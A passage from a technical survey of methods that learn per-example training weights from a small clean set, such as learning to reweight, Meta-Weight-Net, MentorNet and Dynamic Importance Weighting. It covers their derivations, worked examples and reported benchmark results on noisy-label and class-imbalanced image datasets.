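Gradient descent thus raises the weight of an example whose gradient points the same way as the clean-set gradient. The factor $H^{-1}$ reduces the influence of directions in which the training loss curves steeply, because changing a weight moves the trained parameters less in those directions.

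This formula is intractable for large models, as Das, Patel and colleagues explain in *Less is More* (2026). It requires retraining the model for every update of the weights and inverting the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters.

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, avoided the Hessian inverse by differentiating through the training run itself, which can be done backwards or forwards. Working backwards from the end of training requires storing every intermediate state of the model. Working forwards needs little storage when there are few settings to tune, but it takes longer as their number grows, and reweighting has one for every training example. They therefore worked backwards in an experiment they called data hyper-cleaning. The training set was 5,000 images of handwritten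 digits, half with corrupted labels, and the clean set was another 5,000. They learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each training image and capped the sum of the weights, hoping to force the weights of the bad examples to zero.

The weights identified corrupted examples, and the exact cap made little difference. Franceschi and colleagues then used the weights only to filter the images, training a new classifier on the clean set and the images with positive weight. Their model was a linear classifier, which takes little compute to train repeatedly, but a deep network needs a faster method.

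### One trial step per batch

Ren and colleagues replace the full training run with a single step of gradient descent. At training step $t$, with learning rate $\eta$, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ training examples and give each a trial weight $\varepsilon_i$. Write the parameters after a trial step as a function of these weights:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon)=\theta_t-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

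2. Compute the clean-set loss after the trial step, $C(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))$. In practice a batch of clean examples can stand in for the whole set.

3. Differentiate that loss with respect to each trial weight, at $\varepsilon=0$. A small increase in $\varepsilon_i$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell_i$ per unit, so the chain rule gives

$$\left.\frac{\partial C(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))}{\partial\varepsilon_i}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\eta\,\nabla C(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

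4. Reverse the sign and replace negative values with zero. Apart from a constant factor, which the next step cancels, this leaves

$$u_i=\max\big(0,\;\nabla C(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)\big).$$

5. Divide by the total, $w_i=u_i/\sum_k u_k$, so that the weights in the batch sum to 1. If every $u_i$ is zero, all the weights are zero.

6. Discard the trial step and update the model from $\theta_t$ with the weights $w_i$.

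The weight is therefore proportional to the dot product of the example's gradient with the clean-set gradient when that product is positive. Because the trial weights are zero, the trial parameters equal the current ones and the formula in step 3 is exact. *Adaptive Training Distributions with Scalable Online Bilevel Optimization* (2023) and *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing* (2024) start from non-zero weights and get the same dot product as an approximation for small steps.

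Suppose the clean-set gradient is (1, 0) and the batch has three examples:

| Training gradient | Dot product with (1, 0) | After removing negatives | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| (−1, 3) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The weighted gradient is (5/3, 1/3), while equal weights would give (2/3, 1). For a small learning rate, the weighted step lowers the clean-set loss 2.5 times as fast as the equally weighted step. An example's weight depends on the length of its gradient as well as its angle to the clean-set gradient. If the first gradient were (4, 2), its weight would rise to 4/5. An example on which the model makes a large error therefore gets a large weight, provided that correcting the error also helps on the clean set.

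The one-step rule approximates the exact hypergradient by using the current parameters instead of the fully trained ones and replacing $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix. *Not All Unlabeled Data are Equal* (2020) credits the second approximation to Luketina and colleagues. The one-step rule can give wrong weights, and Das and colleagues show a one-parameter problem in which it drives the weight of the right data source to zero.

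Ren and colleagues include the normalisation in step 5 to keep the reweighting from changing the overall learning rate. But if only one example in a batch of 100 has a positive product, normalisation gives it a weight of 1, a hundred times its share in ordinary training. Normalisation also removes the effect of the clean-set gradient's size, so only its direction matters. If the gradient in the table shrank from (1, 0) to (0.001, 0), the three weights would stay the same. This holds even when the model has fitted the clean set so well that the gradient is mostly noise.

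### What the dot product rewards

In a fully connected network, the dot product splits into a sum over layers and clean examples:

$$\nabla C\cdot\nabla\ell_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{l}\,(z_{j,l}\cdot z_{i,l})\,(g_{j,l}\cdot g_{i,l}).$$

Here $m$ is the number of clean examples, $z_{i,l}$ is the input to layer $l$ when the network processes example $i$, and $g_{i,l}$ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output. The factor $z_{j,l}\cdot z_{i,l}$ measures how similar the two examples' inputs to the layer are. The factor $g_{j,l}\cdot g_{i,l}$ measures how well their gradients align. A training example gains weight from clean examples with similar inputs and aligned gradients, and loses weight from those with similar inputs but opposing gradients.

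Recall the photographs of an ambulance and a van, both labelled "ambulance", to which a half-trained model gives the same loss. Take only the last layer and only these two classes. With cross-entropy, $g$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label, which is (0.05, 0.95) − (1, 0) = (−0.95, 0.95) for both photographs. Let the clean set contain one ambulance and one van, correctly labelled, with the same predicted probabilities. Their vectors are (−0.95, 0.95) and (0.05, −0.05). Finally, let the features $z$ all have length 1, with a dot product of 1 between vehicles of the same kind and $s$ between an ambulance and a van. The products with the clean-set gradient are then

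$$\text{ambulance: }\tfrac12(1.805-0.095s),\qquad \text{van: }\tfrac12(1.805s-0.095).$$

If the network's features for the two kinds of vehicle are at right angles ($s=0$), the products are 0.90 and −0.05, and the mislabelled van gets a weight of zero. If the features are half alike ($s=0.5$), the products are 0.88 and 0.40, and the mislabelled van gets nearly half the ambulance's weight. So the rule can separate two examples that no function of the loss could separate, but only as well as the network already distinguishes them. The mislabelled van's weight is positive here unless $s$ is below about 0.05, because the clean van, which the model already classifies well, contributes very little gradient.

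The weights also differ from density ratios. Suppose the training set again has 90 examples from group A and 10 from group B, the clean set is half and half, every A gradient is (1, 0) and every B gradient is (0, 1). The clean-set gradient is then (0.5, 0.5), and its product with every training example's gradient is 0.5. All the examples therefore get equal weights, whereas the importance weight of a B example is nine times that of an A example. The weights move apart only as the model learns A faster than B. When the A gradients have shrunk to (1/3, 0), the products are 1/18 for A and 1/2 for B, so B examples get nine times the weight, though the ratio will keep changing. The rule gives more weight to examples that help with what the model still gets wrong on the clean set, and how common a group is matters only indirectly. The result about density ratios applies to the exact bilevel problem,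 not to the weights at any one step.

### What it costs

Computing the $n$ dot products one by one would require a separate gradient for every example in the batch. Automatic differentiation, the standard software technique for computing gradients, computes them all together by differentiating the clean-set loss back through the trial step. Ren and colleagues count a forward and backward pass on the training batch, another forward and backward pass on the clean batch, a backward pass through the earlier backward pass, and a final backward pass for the real update. They estimate that this takes about three times as long as ordinary training, though a smaller clean batch would reduce the time. They argue that the extra time is worthwhile because it avoids tuning early stopping and other settings.

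### What the convergence lemma guarantees

Ren and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the clean-set loss never rises from one step to the next, whichever training batches are drawn. On average it falls at every step until its gradient is zero. Over the first $T$ steps, the smallest expected squared gradient is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt T$, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent.

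The proof assumes that each step uses the whole clean set, that no training gradient is longer than $\sigma$, and that the gradient of $C$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move. It also uses the weights before normalisation, so the update is $\Delta\theta=-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i u_i\nabla\ell_i$. From the assumption on $C$,

$$C(\theta_{t+1})\le C(\theta_t)+\nabla C\cdot\Delta\theta+\tfrac{L}{2}\|\Delta\theta\|^2.$$

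Wherever $u_i$ isn't zero it equals $\nabla C\cdot\nabla\ell_i$, so the middle term is $-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i u_i^2$, which is never positive. This is the benefit of removing the negative weights and making the rest proportional to the dot products. The last term is at most $\frac{L\eta^2\sigma^2}{2n}\sum_i u_i^2$, and therefore

$$C(\theta_{t+1})\le C(\theta_t)-\frac{\eta}{n}\left(1-\frac{L\eta\sigma^2}{2}\right)\sum_i u_i^2.$$

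The loss can't rise if the learning rate $\eta$ is at most $2/(L\sigma^2)$. The published limit, $2n/(L\sigma^2)$, is too large by a factor of $n$. The error comes from bounding the squared length of a sum of $n$ vectors by the sum of their squared lengths, when it can be $n$ times larger if the vectors are equal. With a batch of 100, the correct limit is a hundredth of the published one. The rest of the argument still holds.

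A more serious gap is that the algorithm in the experiments normalises the weights in each batch to sum to 1, however small the clean-set gradient is. This stops the weights from shrinking along with that gradient, which would otherwise shorten the steps as the model approaches a minimum. A fixed learning rate can therefore overshoot, and the clean-set loss can rise.

Even where it holds, the lemma covers only the loss on the clean examples, not the loss on new data. The proof guarantees progress by assuming that the clean set is part of the training set. As long as the clean-set gradient isn't zero, at least one clean example's gradient must have a positive inner product with it, whatever the rest of the training data are like. Full-batch gradient descent on the clean set alone has the same kind of guarantee if the learning rate is small enough. When Ren and colleagues trained a network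 on only 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, its test accuracy was 46.64%. They say that their method also draws useful information from the larger training set. The experiments support this, but the lemma does not cover it.

*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* points out that convergence does not rule out label memorisation either. A network can fit both the clean images and the wrong labels, and once it has fitted the clean images, their gradient contains little information about which labels are wrong.

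### The experiments of 2018

To test the method on imbalanced data, Ren and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell handwritten fours from nines. The training set had 5,000 images, with nines outnumbering fours by up to 200 to 1, and the clean set was ten of these images, five of each digit. They compared the learned weights with four alternatives: weights inversely proportional to class frequency, class-balanced batches, choosing the nines with the highest loss, and random weights. At 200 to 1, the learned weights raised the error rate by only about two percentage points, while all the alternatives did much worse.

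The labels here are correct, so this experiment tests the loss of weighting effect more directly than the experiments with noisy labels. It is still hard to interpret, because at a class ratio of 200 to 1 there are only about 25 fours. Fixed class weights could fail either because the network interpolates or because 25 examples are too few to learn from. Training also stopped after 8,000 steps, or about 160 passes through the data, so we don't know whether the advantage would have lasted.

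The experiments on noisy labels used CIFAR-10 and its harder relative CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 40% noise. Under uniform flips, a wrong label could be any other class. Under background flips, every wrong label was the same "background" class, as when annotators overlook an object, so the data were imbalanced as well as noisy. The clean set had 1,000 images for uniform flips and ten per class for background flips. For a fairer comparison, Ren and colleagues also gave some of the competing networks extra training on the clean images at the end (fine-tuning). The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five random splits:

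| Training | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 67.97% | 50.66% | 59.54% | 37.82% |
| Random weights | 86.06% | 58.01% | 69.51% | 36.56% |
| Clean images only | 46.64% | 9.94% | 15.90% | 8.06% |
| Equal weights, then fine-tuning | 78.66% | 54.52% | 82.82% | 54.23% |
| Random weights, then fine-tuning | 86.55% | 58.54% | not reported | not reported |
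| Equal weights, stopped early, then fine-tuning | not reported | not reported | 85.19% | 55.22% |
| Learned weights | 86.92% | 61.34% | 86.73% | 59.30% |

The learned weights did best in every column, but the most surprising result is for random weights. Ren and colleagues drew a number from a normal distribution for each example in the batch, set the negative numbers to zero and normalised the rest. Although these weights contain no information about which labels are wrong, on CIFAR-10 with uniform flips they achieved 18.1 of the 19.0 points that the learned weights gained over equal weights. With fine-tuning on the clean images, the difference between random and learned weights was 0.4 points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

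Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser. Under uniform flips, 60% of the images in any class keep the correct label, and each wrong label appears on only about 4% of them. A network that learns the general pattern without memorising labels will therefore mostly be right. As the previous section explained, random weights can't change the final solution of a linear model trained to zero error. The gain from random weights probably means that these networks had not yet memorised the wrong labels when training ended, or that the randomness helped in a way the linear theory leaves out.

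The background flips are better evidence that the learned weights do more than regularise, because random weights helped much less on CIFAR-10 and not at all on CIFAR-100. Ren and colleagues also took a network halfway through training and computed weights for a batch of images it had never seen, some with labels flipped to the background class. Most of the mislabelled images got a weight of zero. But fine-tuning an ordinary network on 100 clean images raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.54% to 82.82%, so most of the improvement over the plain baseline came from having the clean images. Learned weights beat early stopping and fine-tuning by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on CIFAR-100.

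In another test with imbalanced noisy labels on CIFAR, the accuracy of the learned-weight method fell by 6% as the noise rose from zero to 50%, while that of ordinary training fell by more than 40%. With no noise, learned weights did slightly worse than equal weights.

Ren and colleagues found early stopping unnecessary for their method. On CIFAR-10 with background flips, they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value after 40,000 steps. The accuracy of ordinary training, and of a competing method that models the label errors, soon began to fall as the networks overfitted. The accuracy of the network with learned weights held steady until training ended at 80,000 steps, or about 180 passes through the data. The class weights that Byrd and Lipton studied were still losing their effect after several times as many passes. The method therefore resisted label memorisation over a schedule of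 ordinary length, which is useful in practice, but the experiment doesn't establish what would happen if training continued indefinitely.

### Later runs of the method

Google researchers Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reran the method as a baseline for their own in *Distilling Effective Supervision from Severe Label Noise*. With uniform label flips on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.0% at 20% noise and 73.0% at 80%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 67.1% and 35.1%. The method still learned something at 80% noise, but its accuracy fell considerably.

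The method did worse on open-set noise, where some training images come from other datasets and belong to none of the ten classes. In three versions of this test, learned weights reached 81.8%, 81.3% and 85.0%, while the same network with equal weights reached 82.8%, 84.7% and 88.7%. The method may have failed to remove these images because they have no correct label to contradict, and their gradients may still happen to agree with the clean set's.

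Zhang and colleagues' method builds on learned weights and reached 95.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, with only 100 clean images. Little of the improvement over the original method came from better weights. On CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, their version of the original method scored 33.5%. The score rose to 37.0% when they let the algorithm replace suspect labels with the model's own predictions and added stronger random changes to the images. Training on blends of pairs of images then raised it to 61.8%, and penalising inconsistent predictions for altered copies of the same image raised it to 75.4%. They used the blending partly to keep the network from overfitting the clean set, because the weight calculation fails when the clean-set loss gets very small.

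By 2026 the benchmark was close to saturated. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) reports 96.4% and 96.0% on CIFAR-10 at 20% and 50% uniform noise. It also finds that several methods strong on artificial noise do less well on animal photographs with natural labelling errors, so high scores on randomly flipped labels may partly reflect tuning to that kind of noise.

In a course project, *Reimplementation of Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Patil, Boardley and colleagues (2024) tested the method on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, in which one class made up between 50% and 90% of the training images. A small network did better with learned weights than with ordinary training at every level of imbalance, and the gap widened as the imbalance grew.

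They then fine-tuned a pretrained network on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin lesion images in seven classes of very unequal size, using a clean set of three images per class. Balanced accuracy was 65.56% with learned weights, 16.69% with a sampler that drew rare classes more often, and 14.07% with ordinary training. The leading entries in a public competition on the same test data scored between 78% and 88%.

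The gap of about 50 points is probably not a fair measure of the method. Guessing at random among seven classes would give 14.3%, so ordinary training did no better than chance. Ordinary moles make up about two thirds of the dataset, so a network that suffers from imbalance should label too many lesions as moles. The baseline network recognised only 7% of the moles, which suggests that something other than imbalance was wrong with it. Patil and colleagues show that the method can work on a realistic imbalanced dataset with 21 clean images, but not how much it improves on a properly trained alternative. They did not repeat the experiments with noisy labels.

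## Which other methods learn weights while the model trains, and how do they differ?

Learning to reweight computes a new weight each time an example appears in a batch and then discards it. Other methods get the weight from a threshold on the loss, a small second network, or an estimate of the density ratio. The methods also differ in what they fit the weights to and how much trusted data they need.

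### Self-paced learning and MentorNet

Self-paced learning, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2010, needs no clean set. It treats the weights as extra unknowns in the training problem. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *MentorNet*, restate its objective, which apart from a penalty on the parameters is

$$\min_{\theta,\;w_i\in[0,1]}\;\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)-\lambda\sum_i w_i .$$

Without the second term, the best weights would all be zero. With it, each example contributes $w_i(\ell_i-\lambda)$, so for a fixed model the best weight is 1 if the loss is below $\lambda$ and 0 if it is above. Training alternates between choosing the weights and fitting the model to the selected examples, while $\lambda$ gradually rises to include harder ones.

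Substituting the best weights back into the self-paced learning objective gives $\sum_i\min(\ell_i,\lambda)$, minus a constant. For a fixed $\lambda$, the method is therefore ordinary training with each example's loss capped at $\lambda$. An example whose loss is above the cap contributes no gradient, so it can't influence the model. Once the model has fitted a wrong label, that example's loss is below the cap and the example is no longer excluded. Once $\lambda$ exceeds every loss, the method is ERM again.

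Recent work still computes weights directly from the current loss. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a software framework for training language models, and the framework's only reweighting method does this at every step after a warm-up.

MentorNet replaces the threshold with a network. Its inputs are the example's loss, the difference between that loss and a moving average of a chosen percentile of the batch losses, the label, and the share of training completed. A recurrent layer can combine the losses of several epochs, so the weight can depend on how an example's loss has changed. In the CIFAR experiments, however, Jiang and colleagues used only the current epoch's values.

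Jiang and colleagues train MentorNet in one of two ways. In the first, it learns to imitate an existing rule, such as self-paced learning, by minimising that rule's objective. In the second, it learns from a small sample of training examples that someone has marked as correctly or wrongly labelled, with a target weight of 1 for correct labels and 0 for wrong ones. This is an ordinary classification problem and needs no hypergradient. They can repeat it a few times during the run, using the classifier's latest losses as inputs. If the target dataset has no such marks, they train MentorNet on another dataset. A MentorNet trained on a small part of CIFAR-10 also worked on CIFAR-100.

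The marks don't show which correct examples are rare or useful, so this kind of MentorNet addresses label memorisation, not distribution shift. Jiang and colleagues also show that if the weight $g(\ell)$ depends only on the loss and falls as the loss rises, the combined procedure minimises a robust loss, $\int_0^{\ell}g(x)\,dx$, which flattens out for badly fitted examples. The capped loss above is a special case.

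### Meta-Weight-Net: a learned curve from loss to weight

Shu and colleagues use a clean set to learn how the weight should depend on the loss. Their Meta-Weight-Net, written $V(\ell;\Phi)$ below, is a network with the loss as its only input, one hidden layer of 100 units, and an output between 0 and 1. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take a trial step on a batch of $n$ training examples, and write the result as a function of the weight network's parameters $\Phi$:

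$$\hat\theta(\Phi)=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}V(\ell_i(\theta_t);\Phi)\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

2. Update the weight network, with its own learning rate $\beta$, to lower the clean-set loss after the trial step:

$$\Phi_{t+1}=\Phi_t-\beta\,\nabla_\Phi\, C(\hat\theta(\Phi))\big|_{\Phi_t}.$$

3. Discard the trial step and update the model from $\theta_t$, using the weights $V(\ell_i(\theta_t);\Phi_{t+1})$.

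By the chain rule, the second part equals

$$\Phi_{t+1}=\Phi_t+\frac{\eta\beta}{n}\sum_{i}\big[\nabla C(\hat\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)\big]\,\frac{\partial V(\ell_i;\Phi)}{\partial\Phi}.$$

The term in brackets is the dot product from learning to reweight, with the clean-set gradient computed at the trial parameters. Learning to reweight uses the product to set the weight of one example, whereas here it shifts a curve that all the examples share. The curve moves up at that example's loss if the product is positive and down if it is negative.

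The network has 301 parameters, including biases, whereas giving each CIFAR-10 image its own weight would take about 50,000. With a separate weight for every image, the optimiser can raise the weights of whichever images suit the particular photographs in the clean set. A shared curve makes this much harder, because raising the weight of one image with a loss of 2 raises the weight of every image with a loss near 2. The curve also carries over from batch to batch. Shu and colleagues tracked ten mislabelled images during training and found that their weights changed smoothly and settled down, whereas the weights from learning to reweight kept fluctuating.

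Meta-Weight-Net must give equal weights to two examples with equal losses. The ambulance and the mislabelled van in the earlier example both had a loss of 3.0, and with well-separated features their dot products, before rounding, were 0.9025 and −0.0475. Learning to reweight gives the van a weight of zero. Meta-Weight-Net adds the two products, so the weight it gives to a loss of 3.0 falls only if such vans outnumber such ambulances by more than 19 to one, and then the ambulances lose weight as well. A larger weight network wouldn't help, because its input is the same for both. The weight networks of Sugawara and colleagues don't have this limit, because they take features and labels as inputs.

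Shu and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the clean-set loss approaches zero as training goes on. But the theorem assumes a learning rate of $k/T$ for the model over a run of $T$ steps, so the rates add up to $k$ however long the run is. Ordinary training schedules don't satisfy this condition.

### The curves and the results of 2019

On class-imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the learned weight increased with the loss, as in focal loss. With 40% of the labels randomised, the weight decreased as the loss increased, as in self-paced learning. Clothing1M contains a million photographs from shopping sites, with labels taken from the sellers' descriptions, many of them wrong. On this dataset, the weight first increased and then decreased as the loss grew, a pattern found in neither family of fixed rules.

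However, the curves can be quite flat. On Clothing1M, the weights lay between about 0.45 and 0.55. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, they lay between about 0.35 and 0.52. The wrong labels were towards the lower end, but even a weight of 0.35 leaves them with plenty of influence.

For the imbalanced data, Shu and colleagues trained a residual network for 100 epochs with ten clean images per class. The ratios compare the largest class with the smallest:

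| Training | CIFAR-10, 200:1 | CIFAR-10, 10:1 | CIFAR-100, 200:1 | CIFAR-100, 10:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 65.68% | 86.39% | 34.84% | 55.71% |
| Fixed class-balanced weights | 68.89% | 87.49% | 36.23% | 57.99% |
| Equal weights, then fine-tuning on the clean set | 66.08% | 86.42% | 38.22% | 57.44% |
| Learning to reweight | 66.51% | 85.19% | 33.38% | 53.73% |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 68.91% | 87.84% | 37.91% | 58.46% |

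Meta-Weight-Net beat fixed class-balanced weights at every level of imbalance tested, but by just 0.02 to 2.5 points, and the fixed weights need only the class counts. On CIFAR-100 with 200:1 imbalance, fine-tuning on the clean images did slightly better than Meta-Weight-Net.

The gains were larger with wrong labels. These results are for uniform noise, with 1,000 clean images and a larger network trained for 40 epochs:

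| Training | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 68.07% | 53.12% | 51.11% | 30.92% |
| Self-paced learning | 86.41% | 53.10% | 46.31% | 19.08% |
| MentorNet | 87.33% | 82.80% | 61.39% | 36.87% |
| Learning to reweight | 86.92% | 82.24% | 60.79% | 48.15% |
| Loss correction with trusted data | 88.28% | 83.49% | 61.31% | 50.81% |
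| Meta-Weight-Net | 89.27% | 84.07% | 67.73% | 58.75% |

Self-paced learning did well in one column and no better than equal weights in the others, which suggests that its threshold is hard to set. Meta-Weight-Net did best in every column, but loss correction beat it on both datasets at 40% noise when the wrong labels went to only a few similar classes. On Clothing1M, Meta-Weight-Net reached 73.72%, compared with 68.94% for ordinary training and 73.47% for the best competitor. Later methods have far surpassed the CIFAR-10 scores.

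### Dynamic Importance Weighting

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, return to the density ratio and examine why estimating it works so badly for photographs. The ratio is a function of the whole image and its label, so it may be no easier to learn than the classification task. An estimator therefore needs features from a deep network, most naturally the classifier. But the classifier needs the weights to learn features suited to the target distribution. Fang and colleagues call this a circular dependency.

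One way around it is to train a classifier without weights, estimate the ratio once from its features, and train a second classifier with the resulting weights. Fang and colleagues call this static importance weighting, and object that the features come from a model biased towards the training distribution. Their own method, Dynamic Importance Weighting, does the following for each batch:

1. Pass a batch of training examples and a batch of clean examples through the current model.
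2. Hold the model fixed and estimate the weights from its features or its losses.
3. Hold the weights fixed and update the model.

Unlike learning to reweight and Meta-Weight-Net, it never has to differentiate through a trial step.

Fang and colleagues prove that the ratio computed on features equals the true density ratio if the mapping from examples to features is fixed, deterministic and invertible. Holding the model fixed in the second step satisfies the first condition, and switching off dropout satisfies the second. Invertibility is harder to guarantee. If the network gives two kinds of example the same features, the ratio on those features is an average of their true ratios.

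The estimation itself uses kernel mean matching, an older technique. A simple way to estimate the ratio is to choose weights that make the average of the weighted training data equal the average of the target data. Kimura and Hino point out that matching a finite number of such moments need not give the true ratio, and that kernel mean matching gets around this by matching them all. Let $z_i$ be the features or losses of the $n$ training examples and $z'_j$ those of the $m$ clean ones. Let $k(z,z')$ be a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 when its two arguments coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The method minimises

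$$w^\top K w-2\kappa^\top w,\qquad K_{ij}=k(z_i,z_j),\qquad \kappa_i=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}k(z_i,z'_j),$$

subject to an upper limit on each weight and an average weight close to 1. The term with $\kappa$ favours training examples that resemble clean ones. The term with $K$ penalises weight on training examples that resemble many others in the batch.

For example, suppose six of ten training examples have a loss near 0.1 and four have a loss near 5, while nine of ten clean examples are near 0.1 and one is near 5. If the kernel is about 1 within each group and 0 between them, the solution gives each low-loss training example a weight of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and each high-loss example a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. As the model improves on clean examples, fewer of them have high losses, and the weight of high-loss training examples falls towards zero.

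Matching losses is a weaker aim than estimating the density ratio, because many sets of weights can make the weighted training losses resemble the clean losses under the current model. Like Meta-Weight-Net, it also can't distinguish between training examples with equal losses, so the ambulance and the van again get the same weight. Matching features can separate them, but Fang and colleagues do this class by class, and on CIFAR-100 a batch contains too few images of each class.

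They argue that learning to reweight may overfit the clean set because it directly minimises the loss on very few examples, whereas their method estimates a definite quantity. This argument is stronger for the feature version of their method than for the loss version, which they recommend.

### Does updating the features matter?

With 40% uniform noise and 1,000 clean images, Dynamic Importance Weighting reached 80.40% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.69% for learning to reweight and 69.59% for equal weights. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 53.66%, 42.15% and 46.34%. Kernel mean matching on raw pixels scored only 44.31% on CIFAR-10, far below equal weights, so deep features or losses clearly help. Fang and colleagues also separated the parts of the method, again on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise:

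| How the weights are estimated | From features | From losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once, with a pretrained network | 65.58% | 76.39% |
| In every batch, with a pretrained network that stays frozen | 78.23% | 75.27% |
| In every batch, with a pretrained network that keeps training | 78.75% | 80.10% |
| In every batch, with a network trained from scratch | 77.48% | 80.40% |

If biased features were the main problem, letting the network keep training should help most. It does when the example weights are estimated from losses, adding about five points. When they are estimated from features, it adds only half a point, and nearly all the improvement comes from re-estimating the weights in every batch with the same frozen network. Those weights change only because each batch is compared with a different random sample of clean images, so some of the gain may come from the randomness itself, as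 with the random weights that Ren and colleagues tried.

The test on class imbalance bears more directly on the loss of weighting effect. Two of the ten classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, had 100 or 200 times fewer training images than the others, and the test set was balanced. Since only the class frequencies differed, Fang and colleagues could also train with the true density ratios:

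| Weights | 100:1 | 200:1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 83.48% | 79.12% |
| True density ratios | 83.29% | 80.22% |
| Learning to reweight | 81.96% | 79.37% |
| Dynamic Importance Weighting | 84.02% | 81.37% |

The standard deviations are between 1 and 2.4 points, so the true ratios made no clear difference. This matches the theory's prediction for a network that fits its training data, but with only 20 to 40 images per rare class, noise could also explain it. Dynamic Importance Weighting's small lead can't come from recovering the density ratio more accurately, because weighting by the exact ratio did slightly worse.

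Fang and colleagues also measured how far the learned weights were from the true ones. At 100:1, the average absolute error was 0.45 for Dynamic Importance Weighting and 1.66 for learning to reweight. Equal weights would have a slightly lower error of 0.40, calculated from the class sizes, because they are nearly right for the 32,000 common images. But they are badly wrong for the 80 rare images, whose true weight is 80.2. The root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily, is 3.19 for Dynamic Importance Weighting and would be 3.96 for equal weights.

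### Targets outside the training support

Importance weighting needs the support of the training distribution, the set of examples to which it gives positive probability, to cover the target support. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) study the case where it doesn't in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*. If part of the target support lies outside the training support, the weighted risk omits that part and is always too low. Learning to reweight and Meta-Weight-Net have a similar problem because they use the clean set only to judge training examples.

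The omission isn't always harmful. In one of their illustrations, the training data fill two squares, one above the other, with red points in the upper one and blue points in the lower. The target adds two squares to the right. If the new squares have the same colours, a horizontal boundary learned from the training data also works there. If the colours are reversed, the boundary misclassifies every point in the new squares, and accuracy across all four squares is 50%.

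Their generalised importance weighting splits the target risk in two:

$$R=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{inside}}[\ell]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}[\ell],$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the target inside the training support. A one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that a dataset occupies, is fitted to the features of a briefly trained network and sorts the clean examples into the two groups. The inside group serves as the clean set for Dynamic Importance Weighting. The outside group joins the training data directly, with an ordinary loss.

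In one test, all the training digits were red, while the test digits were split equally between red, green and blue. The clean set had two images per digit. Dynamic Importance Weighting scored 39.50%, Learning to reweight 38.39% and Meta-Weight-Net 39.26%, about what a model would get by classifying the red digits almost perfectly and guessing the rest. Generalised importance weighting reached 93.87%. But ordinary pretraining followed by training on the clean images reached 80.40%, so most of the gain came from training on examples of the missing colours.

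The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100 when its classes were grouped into 20 broader ones and the training set contained two of the five original classes in each group. Generalised importance weighting scored 59.73% and Dynamic Importance Weighting 55.78%. A domain adaptation method that pulls images of the same class together in feature space scored higher than both, at 60.87%.

### One gradient step instead of an exact solution

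Dynamic Importance Weighting solves the matching problem to convergence in every batch, although the next model update makes the solution outdated. Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting, which Fang and colleagues published in 2026, instead takes a single gradient step on the weights. It stores each example's weight and uses it as the starting point the next time the example appears. It also allows other measures of mismatch between the two distributions, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Two extensions from 2025, for aligning language models and for learning from positive and unlabelled examples, still require the original method's extra computation.

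The 2026 experiments compare several of these methods after 400 epochs, with 40% uniform noise and 1,000 clean images:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 62.92% | 38.65% | 18 |
| Random weights | 82.74% | 53.63% | not reported |
| Learning to reweight | 82.39% | 56.05% | 121 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 68.93% | 38.36% | 152 |
| Dynamic Importance Weighting | 85.38% | 61.39% | 110 |
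| Accelerated version, Kullback–Leibler | 87.05% | 63.42% | 39 |

Random weights again matched Learning to Reweight on CIFAR-10, but both versions of Dynamic Importance Weighting beat them on both datasets. Meta-Weight-Net did no better than equal weights on CIFAR-100 in these runs, which were ten times as long as those of Shu and colleagues.

Like Meta-Weight-Net, the Kullback–Leibler version learns a function from loss to weight. Its function is a sum of bumps centred on the losses of clean examples, so a training example whose loss is far from all of these gets a weight near zero. In the CIFAR-10 runs, most mislabelled images got weights near zero, whereas Shu and colleagues' curve assigned them 0.35 or more. This may be why the two methods' results differed so much, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

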